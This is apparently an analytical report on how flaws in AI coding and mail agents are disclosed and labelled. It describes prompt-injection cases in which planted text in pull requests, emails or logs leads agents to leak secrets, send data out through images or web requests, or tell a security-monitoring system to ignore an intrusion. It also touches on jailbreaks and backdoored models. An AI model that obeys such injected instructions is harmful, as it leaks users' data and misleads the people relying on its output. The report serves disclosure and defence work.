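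By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. Only projects that had given such workflows access to secrets were therefore exposed to attacks through pull requests.

Guan's account and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* give the vendors' responses:

| Vendor | Reply | Change to the product | Bounty |
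|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical (9.4), but said the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation | $100 |
| Google | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the flaw an "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

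GitHub had at first said that it couldn't reproduce the attack and that the issue did not present a significant security risk. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code showing that GitHub had built a filter to keep secrets away from the commands the agent runs, which made it hard to argue that the leak was acceptable behaviour.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 15 April 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not assign CVE identifiers or publish security advisories. None of them answered Lyons's questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reports no CVEs or advisories.

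Anthropic warned users in the tool's documentation to use the tool only on trusted pull requests, and to require a project maintainer's approval before workflows run on outsiders' contributions. Customers who reread the documentation could protect themselves, but they couldn't learn from a general warning that someone had stolen keys through the tool, or which version contains the change.

That information matters because a project can stay on one specific version of a workflow tool, a practice called pinning. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users pinned to a vulnerable version. Without a CVE record, their scanning tools can't flag that version. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so its users had no update to install, but a notice could have prompted them to replace their keys and check old issues for hidden instructions.

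The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This is a weak excuse, since the vendors had already used much of the ordinary disclosure process. Anthropic had raised the flaw's CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan showed, at its request, that he could steal more sensitive data. The CVE rules also recommend an identifier for a vulnerability that has no fix, so an architectural limitation can qualify for one.

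Anthropic did obtain an identifier in a later case. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covers similar flaws in agent workflows, which researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI all released mitigations, and Anthropic's flaw was assigned CVE-2026-54316.

### Repairs that leave other routes open

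Anthropic's fix blocked the command that Guan had used to list the secrets. Guan pointed out that other commands could read the same data, and recommended giving the agent only the tools its job requires. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle with different instructions, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. Google gave its agent new instructions but did not change its tools.

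Microsoft later found a related gap in another Anthropic tool, Claude Code Action. Anthropic could run the agent's commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but the file-reading function worked outside the sandbox. An injection could use it to read Anthropic's API key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released version 2.1.128, which blocked access to the sensitive system files. Microsoft named that version in its article, so customers can check whether they have it.

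A partial repair makes it hard to choose a publication date. Customers may never hear about the flaw if the finder waits until no injection can work, but publishing after the first repair shows attackers where to look for another route. The GitHub cases support publishing once the vendor has had a reasonable time to respond, because customers could reduce the danger themselves. Microsoft advises that a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate externally, and a project can follow that advice without knowing the wording of an attack.

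It is also hard to tell whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, because an injection that rarely works can fail many tests in a row even if the repair did nothing. If the vendor instead removes the agent's access to the secret, an engineer can check directly that the access is gone.

### Grok, Gemini and changes nobody announced

In 2026 Adversa AI found an indirect injection that leaked users' data from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) gives this timeline:

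- On 3 June, Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI directly and through its HackerOne bounty programme. The company acknowledged the report, but gave no details and no date for a repair.
- On 4 and 10 August, Adversa AI tried again to coordinate publication and received no response.
- On 19 August, the attack still worked.
- On 20 August, Adversa AI published its findings without the attack text.

Rehberger had also struggled to get a Grok leak fixed. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* recounts that he reported a way to leak a user's messages, and xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. After his initial report, xAI had added the user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt, which made the flaw more harmful because it could then expose those details too.

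Adversa AI used the same technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but did not report this to Google because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Google could have learned from a report how attackers were hiding instructions from its filters, whatever the instructions were for. Adversa AI could also have told Google through the feedback function in Google's products, which accepts reports of bad content.

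The attack's success rate against Gemini nevertheless fell sharply between June and August. Neither Adversa AI nor users could tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. An attack that becomes less reliable without a documented fix could become more reliable again after another update.

The risk of such a reversal depends on the type of fix. The instructions Google added for the GitHub agent are a probabilistic defence, and the next model may follow them less reliably. The file restriction in Claude Code Action is deterministic, so it still applies when Anthropic changes the model. Developers can still lose a deterministic protection by leaving it out of another version of the product, as OpenAI did when it left the image check out of ChatGPT's macOS app. Vendors therefore need to repeat old attacks whenever they update the model or the software around it.

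Microsoft does announce some repairs that customers don't have to install, as it did with its CVE records for EchoLeak and CoSnitch.

### The unfixed flaw in Cursor

On 14 July 2026 Mindgard published a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that did not involve prompt injection. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor searched several places, including the project itself, for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. If an attacker had put a malicious program named git.exe in the project's top folder, Cursor would run it automatically and again at intervals while the project stayed open.

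Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* states that the attack needs no prompt injection or manipulation of the model. The CVE record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), accordingly lists the flaw under CWE-426, the entry for programs that search for files in places an attacker can control. The case is still relevant to injection because Cursor's reasons for rejecting the report would also apply to many injection reports.

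Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor the same day. When follow-up messages brought no confirmation, it asked publicly for a security contact. Cursor's security chief said an automated process had failed and invited Mindgard to submit the report through the company's private bounty programme. HackerOne, which handled the programme's reports, closed this one as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the attack and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard says Cursor did not answer its later requests for an update.

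A Cursor spokesperson first told the news site Dark Reading only that the company was addressing the flaw and would get back to Mindgard, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. In a fuller reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said customers decide which projects, prompts, outside content and tools to bring into Cursor, so its bounty generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious material already being there. It also pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. Cursor accepted responsibility for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

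Under that rule, Cursor could exclude almost any indirect injection, because the attack works only once the attacker's text is in the agent's context. The argument is particularly weak for the git.exe flaw, where the developer opened a folder and Cursor ran a program from it without asking.

Mindgard's publication of the unfixed flaw gave attackers a method that takes almost no skill to copy. It also let users protect themselves by opening unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Publication was defensible because Mindgard had tried to reach Cursor for seven months, and it brought results. VulnCheck published the CVE record three days later. In August, Cursor announced that it no longer searched the opened folder for Git, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

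Customers had trouble finding out about the fix. In a Cursor forum post titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a user wrote that the press had quoted a spokesperson saying the company addressed the flaw on 13 July. Cursor's own site had no advisory or release note naming a fixed version. The user explained that many companies' security reviews won't accept press coverage in place of a vendor statement. Cursor called this fair feedback, updated its earlier post and said it would work on how it communicates such issues.

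### Sending one report to several vendors

Guan reported essentially the same attack to three companies, each of which used its own form and made its own decision. He expects the attack to work on other agents too, including ones that read email or Slack messages. Someone who finds such an attack can't privately warn every company that has built a vulnerable agent, and often won't know which companies those are.

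CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, coordinates the disclosure of ordinary software flaws that affect several vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that the institute also set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team's work, says people who find a problem in one AI product don't usually check whether other vendors' products share it.

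Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the institute handles reports of flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can submit a report through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinating disclosure. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review it and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notes about the flaw, which could have given users of the GitHub agents the warning they didn't get.

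In 2025, 34 authors proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the plan. The center would receive standardised reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, from model developers to application makers. For sensitive flaws, it would set how long to wait before publication and help settle requests for more time.

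Each report would describe the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, the proposal also recommends including statistics on how often the bad result appears. Someone who found an injection that works 8% of the time could then report that rate and the number of attempts behind it. This would give an analyst more information than a pass or fail under OpenAI's 50% rule.

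Some of the same researchers have since built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The team surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that people who find flaws often don't know where to report them, and that the organisations receiving reports rarely share them.

FLARE-AI requires six pieces of information and accepts up to 30, showing only the questions relevant to the case. It then suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the finder chooses among them. VINCE is one possible destination. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. When they released the tool on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration,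 and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

Sharing details of an unfixed flaw more widely makes a leak more likely. A coordinator can reduce this risk by choosing recipients carefully and setting a common publication date. But it can't force a vendor to respond, so it might not have gotten a faster fix from xAI or Cursor.

*Position* (2024), an essay on the gap between AI security and established disclosure practice, argues that attempts to adapt existing processes will fail. It says some of their shortcomings can be fixed now, but others remain unresolved, including how to treat intellectual property and who owns a vulnerability. Ownership was hard to assign in the GitHub workflows, where one company made the model, GitHub ran the workflow, and the project's maintainers decided which secrets the agent could reach. Still, each of the three vendors had identified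 its own product and paid for the report, so they could have published advisories without settling ownership first.

### British advice on reporting safeguard bypasses

In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on what AI developers could borrow from software vulnerability disclosure. It concerns bypasses of AI safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse of a model. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a passage that lists indirect prompt injection and agent hijacking alongside jailbreaks as ways to bypass safeguards. The advice therefore covers reports that many bug bounty programs treat separately.

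Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the recommendations. Developers should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what a successful attack looks like. They should look for and deal with weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing an exchange.

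The agencies warned that sorting reports could take considerable work, and that a disclosure programme doesn't by itself make a model secure. They left open how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. They also asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where someone will deploy the model.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test AI products may break the terms of service even when they use only their own accounts. Longpre and Appel note that broad bans on reverse engineering or automatic data collection can deter such testing. Guan got GitHub to reopen his report by reverse-engineering part of Copilot. A strict ban on reverse engineering could keep researchers from gathering the evidence an analyst needs.

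The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. A technical safe harbour would protect them from account bans. A ban can end a study on its own, because the researcher can no longer use the product or check whether a fix works. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that the proposal's research team examined seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

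In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording for a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. That promise is useful for injection tests because they often involve several companies. For example, a test of Anthropic's agent in a GitHub workflow uses both companies' services, and neither company can waive the other's right to sue.

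HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that the company offers separate statements for conventional security research and AI research. If a vendor adopts only one, a researcher could be unsure which kind of research an injection test counts as.

GitHub promises not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It can warn other affected companies about a reported flaw by sharing technical information that doesn't identify the finder, but only after it notifies the finder and the other company commits not to sue. Sharing the finder's name requires the finder's written permission.

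The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne wants to extend similar protection to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. The department's policy limits only prosecutions, so researchers still need commitments from companies to protect them against private lawsuits.

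### The European duty to report exploited flaws

From 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about actively exploited vulnerabilities in "products with digital elements", a category that includes software. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It does not name prompt injection, but it makes no exception for flaws involving an AI model. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of AI-specific vulnerabilities.

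An injection flaw can therefore fall under the Act's notification duty if it affects a covered product and there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Under another recital, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The demonstrations by Guan and Adversa AI would not trigger the duty by themselves, even though both showed that an attacker could steal data.

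The Act also covers remote processing on the manufacturer's servers if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. This can include the servers behind an assistant's desktop or phone app. The recitals exclude websites that do not support the functionality of a product with digital elements, so a chatbot offered only through a website is harder to bring under the Act.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The notifications go to a designated national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users about the vulnerability and any steps they can take to protect themselves.

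## Does a weakness of the model count as a vulnerability of the product?

A CVE record has to name an affected product. For the mail assistant, that could be the assistant itself or the LLM inside it. Most CNAs name the application. GitLab's record from October 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists GitLab as the product. The listed fix is for customers to upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5 or 19.4.2, with no action required from whoever trained the model. Security specialists disagree about whether a model's tendency to follow injected text should ever count as a vulnerability in its own right.

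### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

The chip maker NVIDIA thinks it almost never should. The argument in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A CVE identifier tracks a discrete flaw that someone can fix.
2. A model that follows an attacker's text is performing inference (computing an output from an input) as designed.
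3. All models of this kind share the trait, so it is not a flaw in any particular one.
4. An identifier for a model would therefore not help anyone fix anything.

NVIDIA's example for language models is the jailbreak, but the same reasoning applies to indirect injection. The company would assign CVE identifiers to the software around the model. For instance, if a model file can run malicious code when a program loads it, the CVE would belong to the program or the file format.

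NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has backdoored by tampering with their training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The resulting weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a specific file that customers can identify and replace. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE, although it thinks checks on where models and data come from are often a better remedy. The CVE rules also let a CNA treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to include a backdoor.

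### What the comparison with SQL injection supports

NVIDIA supports its argument with the example of blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as its makers intended, and the fault is in the application that let the attacker query it. In NVIDIA's view, an application that exposes a model to malicious input without controlling access or detecting the attack has the same fault.

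In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), security writer Daniel Miessler reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. He points out that everyone accepts SQL injection as a vulnerability, because the database can't tell the structure of a query from the text a user supplied. An LLM can't reliably tell instructions from data either, so he thinks consistency requires calling prompt injection a vulnerability too.

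The SQL injection precedent is not enough to support his argument. He cites CWE-89, which describes a type of weakness, and CWE already has an entry for prompt injection too. When a web shop pastes a visitor's text into a query, the resulting CVE record lists the shop's software, not the database, as the affected product, so the precedent supports NVIDIA's position on which product to name.

But the comparison also leaves out a difference in what the application developer can do. A database maker offers parameterised queries, so a developer who ignores them has made an avoidable mistake. No model maker offers an equivalent, as Miessler himself concedes. David C calls the comparison dangerous because people who know web security may expect an equally complete fix. NVIDIA recommends detecting malicious input, but this is not a complete fix. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden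 phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The mail assistant's developer can't reliably prevent the injection, but can reliably prevent the theft by closing the routes through which data can leave. It is fair to hold the developer responsible for leaving a route open, but much less fair to do so for every false sentence an injected email causes the assistant to write.

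SQL injection also took a long time to bring under control. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies add LLMs to most of their applications. Suppliers of components can provide better defaults too, so model makers should still help despite this history.

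### Whether the model is working as designed

"As designed" can refer to the computation or to the behaviour the maker wanted. If it refers to the computation, NVIDIA's premise is true, but the same reasoning would rule out a CVE for a model with a planted backdoor, and NVIDIA would allow that CVE. The backdoored model also applies its weights to the input exactly as its software specifies.

If the phrase refers to the intended behaviour, the premise is doubtful, because model makers train their models to resist injection. A model that follows instructions in a stranger's email has failed to do what its maker trained it to do. Some makers advertise the results of this training. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as nearly immune to injection in Anthropic's own software.

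The maker's intention isn't decisive, because the CVE definition of a vulnerability includes violations of an implicit security policy. One precedent is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner's face. Owners expect the phone to stay locked for other people, however the recognition works. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) notes that Apple said it fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave few details, but it evidently treated a fault it could repair by improving a model as a vulnerability.

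The mail assistant's customers similarly expect that strangers can't read their mail. The model maker has promised less. Anthropic publishes the result of a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A developer who knows this figure can't claim that Anthropic promised the model would keep attackers out. It was the assistant's developer that broke a promise, which is a better reason than NVIDIA's for naming the assistant in the record.

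### Flaws without a fix

NVIDIA's requirement that a flaw be fixable conflicts with the CVE rules, which recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists, even for products their makers no longer support. If a record covers only products that no longer get fixes, the CNA must mark it as "unsupported-when-assigned". Customers can still use such a record to decide whether to isolate the product or stop using it.

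Miessler argues that a risk can be a vulnerability even when it is unavoidable and accepted. His example is the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks through crowds of thousands, even though his job requires it and his guards accept the risk. Miessler also thinks the label is useful, because engineers who regard the confusion of instructions and data as simply how LLMs work may stop looking for designs that avoid it, such as a way to sign genuine instructions.

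His argument concerns risk in general, but a CVE identifier has a narrower purpose. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and in practice "known" often means that the flaw has a CVE. Spring and colleagues point out that a CVE for a flaw without a known remedy would stay open indefinitely. If every LLM had such a CVE, a company with a strict policy would have to stop using LLMs or grant a permanent exception. Staff who see the same exception on every AI product would learn little from it.

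Miessler agrees that bug bounties can demand a specific attack with demonstrated impact, because they exist to find particular problems, whereas a company's own security engineers have to consider the overall risk.

### Flaws that a whole class of products shares

A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if many products share it. MD5, for example, is an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Researchers found ways to make two different files with the same fingerprint, and this flaw in the algorithm itself has the identifier CVE-2004-2761. Flaws in communication protocols, the agreed formats in which computers exchange data, have CVE identifiers too.

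CNAs have not handled shared flaws consistently. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to load web pages. Rapid Reset affected many products but got one identifier, for the protocol. CONTINUATION Flood got dozens of identifiers for individual products and none for the protocol. Neither flaw affected every use of HTTP/2, and no single repair fixed either one. The two cases offer precedents for both a shared identifier for a model and separate ones for the applications built on it.

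A closer precedent is a note CERT/CC published in March 2020 on neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence the input can make such a network misclassify it, for example by wearing specially made glasses that fool facial recognition. CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and knew of no complete solution. It recommended training the model on examples of attacks and protecting the system around it, which divides the work between the people who train a model and those who deploy it.

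The note has no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC's parent institute, asked whether it should have one and found that the CVE rules of the time favoured a single identifier for the algorithm. But several of them and their fellow analysts thought the problem belonged in CWE, as a type of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no vendor to repair it, and many systems that use it never receive input from an attacker.

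Commercial LLMs avoid the problem of having no owner, because each has a maker and usually a version name. Spring and colleagues also considered identifiers for individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from two models that detect people in images. A record for one of those models could include specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, while a record for gradient descent could include only general advice. But this approach would require many records, because every trained model available at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences.

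They also found that CVSS didn't work well at this level. It rates the reasonable worst case, but the same algorithm might sort holiday photographs or steer a car. Their trial score for the gradient descent flaw was 10.0, the maximum. Scoring an LLM would raise the same problem. One model could run both the mail assistant and a translation tool with no private data to leak, and a single score can't describe the danger of both.

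CERT/CC has continued to publish notes on shared flaws. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered services from eight companies, although one of them, DeepSeek, denied that its case was an architectural vulnerability. Such a note lets CERT/CC warn many suppliers about a technique without claiming that each product has a separate flaw.

### When one model resists better than another

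NVIDIA is right that all LLMs are vulnerable to prompt injection, but attacks succeed much more often on some than on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The models worked as agents in 41 invented situations, such as sorting email or reviewing code. In most situations, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

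The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Participants could see the conversation before writing the injection and knew which action they had to cause, so the rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. They also chose which models to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names.

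*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark, also found large differences between models. Attacks succeeded in 41.9% of runs against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview and in 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's completion rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an injection was present, so an attacker who can't steal a message from the mail assistant might still keep it from answering.

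Makers can also reduce a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, so it is not a fixed property of LLMs. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5.

A poor score on prompt injection tests doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable in the CVE sense. Someone would have to decide what rate of successful attacks is acceptable, and the measured rate depends on the tests used. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could also treat a model's training against injection like a filter, and not count bypassing it as a vulnerability.

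A sudden drop in a model's resistance to prompt injection would be a stronger case for calling a weakness a vulnerability. Suppose a model maker releases an update that follows hidden instructions in 30% of tests, up from 3% in the previous version, and traces the change to a mistake in training. The flaw would be specific to that version, and customers could avoid it by going back to the old one. It would meet NVIDIA's own condition that an identifier should help users recognise and remedy a problem in a particular model.

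However, customers would have to know which model their assistant uses. Spring and colleagues observe that commercial products rarely disclose this, so a scanning tool might be unable to match the record to the mail assistant. The application developer would have to pass the warning on to customers.

### Treating the whole system as the product

The argument for counting the model's weakness as a product vulnerability is that an employer who buys the mail assistant gets the model, the search function, the display and the network rule as one product. The employer can't retrain the model or rewrite the display, and the confidential message has leaked no matter which component failed. On this view, the company that sold the assistant is responsible for all its components, including those it bought from someone else.

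Test results support judging the system as a whole. VentureBeat reports that, in figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

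With an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that some of the situations tested were much harder to attack than others. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's average rate will hold in a mail assistant, and has to test the complete product.

A second argument is that each company can hold the other responsible. The model maker can say that it warned developers about injection and this developer left a route open, while the developer can say that it labelled the email correctly and the model obeyed it anyway. Both may be right. If the developer then blocks the image and the case is closed, nobody has looked at why the model followed the email, and another application built on the same model may leak data by a different route.

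The CVE rules partly address this gap. A vendor that is a CNA and learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier and let it decide first whether to assign an identifier, provided the supplier is also a CNA, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. But if everyone accepts that the model was working as designed, the component has no vulnerability, and the vendor doesn't have to tell the supplier anything under this rule.

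Model makers can work on the cause without a CVE, as Anthropic did when it reduced its models' susceptibility to prompt injection. They also learn about attacks from other sources, such as the competition, whose organisers gave participating companies the attacks that had worked on their models. But a small developer that stays with an older model doesn't benefit from these improvements, and its customers may not know that a more resistant version exists.

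Treating everything as one product can also mislead customers. If a record shows only that the assistant was vulnerable and is now fixed, they could believe that injection no longer works on it, when the developer has blocked only one route of attack.

### One identifier for each missing barrier

The bug hunter Joseph Thacker takes a middle position in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025). He argues that in about 95% of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and the actual bug is what the application lets the model do afterwards. The percentage is his estimate, not a count of reports.

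His example is also an assistant that reads email, and he finds three separate bugs in it:

| How the data leaves | Thacker's remedy |
|---|---|
| The application automatically loads an image from the attacker's server | Ask the user before loading outside content, or load images only from a short list of trusted sites |
| The assistant emails a summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve every outgoing message |
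| The assistant requests a web page whose address contains the data | Forbid web requests, ask for approval, or allow only addresses the user supplied |

An attacker could use almost the same email for all three, and Thacker complains that bounty staff close such reports as duplicates because each mentions prompt injection. He acknowledges a financial interest, but his argument is consistent with the CVE rules on independently fixable flaws. He advises finders to name the bug in the report's title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

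Some of his remedies are less dependable than others. The EchoLeak attack got past a list of trusted sites, and users may approve requests without reading them. Still, an engineer can test each remedy without predicting what the model will do.

In Thacker's remaining 5% of cases, no barrier is missing. He describes an AI system that reads a company's security logs and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. An intruder who gets text into the logs could instruct the system to ignore the intrusion. The harm is the wrong answer itself, as the system hasn't sent data anywhere or used a tool it shouldn't have. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the system. Thacker accepts that the injection is a vulnerability in such cases and that developers can only make it less likely.

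The false bank warning in the mail assistant's summary is a similar case. The developer could show the original email next to the summary, which would help a careful reader. But the only way to stop the warning from appearing is to make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, and the model maker can do much more about that than the developer.

### A risk that remains after every repair

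David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more concerned with how to build these systems than with how to label their flaws. He wants the people responsible for a system's risks to plan for successful injections and to distrust any supplier who claims to stop injections completely. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

For planning purposes, he assumes that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. He therefore recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. One rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. He also advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones may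 expose them.

Applying the privilege rule strictly would considerably limit the mail assistant. An outsider can email the victim but isn't allowed to read her mailbox, so the model should have no access to her other messages while it reads the outsider's email. The developer could have the model summarise outside mail separately, without any tools, but the summary might still contain the attacker's instructions, so it would need the same restrictions as the email. The victim could then no longer ask the assistant to compare a supplier's offer with a confidential budget, even though that may be why her employer bought the assistant.

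OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications, published in August. It recommends designing the system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although it would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says there are few recorded incidents because companies work hard to prevent prompt injection. That is plausible, but incomplete records could also explain the low number.

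David C's advice doesn't justify closing reports by calling the problem a remaining risk, though a vendor could misuse the idea that way, as vendors have with lists of known issues. He accepts that a model will sometimes obey a stranger's email, so he expects the developer to limit what can happen next. If an assistant loads images from any address, its developer hasn't limited the risk by design.

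### What each position requires for the mail assistant

Suppose a researcher shows that the attacker's email can make the assistant leak a confidential message through an image or through a calendar invitation. The positions assign the work as follows:

| Position | CVE identifiers | Application developer | Model maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: flaws belong to applications | For the assistant, none for the model | Closes both routes and tries to detect malicious email | Has nothing to repair unless someone poisoned the weights | Checks whether messages leaked before the repair |
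| The whole system is the product | For the assistant, with the model as part of the cause | Closes both routes, reports the injection to the model maker and considers a more resistant model | Investigates the injection and tests later versions against it | Deals with the developer alone |
| Thacker: one bug per missing barrier | One for the image route and one for the calendar route | Fixes and tests each route separately | Has nothing to repair in this case | Checks that the developer has fixed both |
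| David C: a permanent risk to limit by design | Not addressed | Restricts what the model can reach while it reads outside mail, and logs its actions | Makes injections less likely to work, without promising to stop them | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

For this leak, NVIDIA's argument, Thacker's and the whole-product view all lead to a CVE record that names the assistant, and under all three the developer has to close the same two routes. Under David C's advice, the developer would also have to limit the assistant's access even where nobody has demonstrated a leak.

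The positions differ more on the false bank warning. NVIDIA would still look for the fault in the application, although the application has no open route for the developer to close. Under Thacker's exception, the injection itself would be the vulnerability. Under the whole-product view, the developer would be responsible for a fault that mainly the model maker can reduce. The developer can report the email to the model maker, switch to a model that resists it better, or stop offering summaries of mail from strangers.
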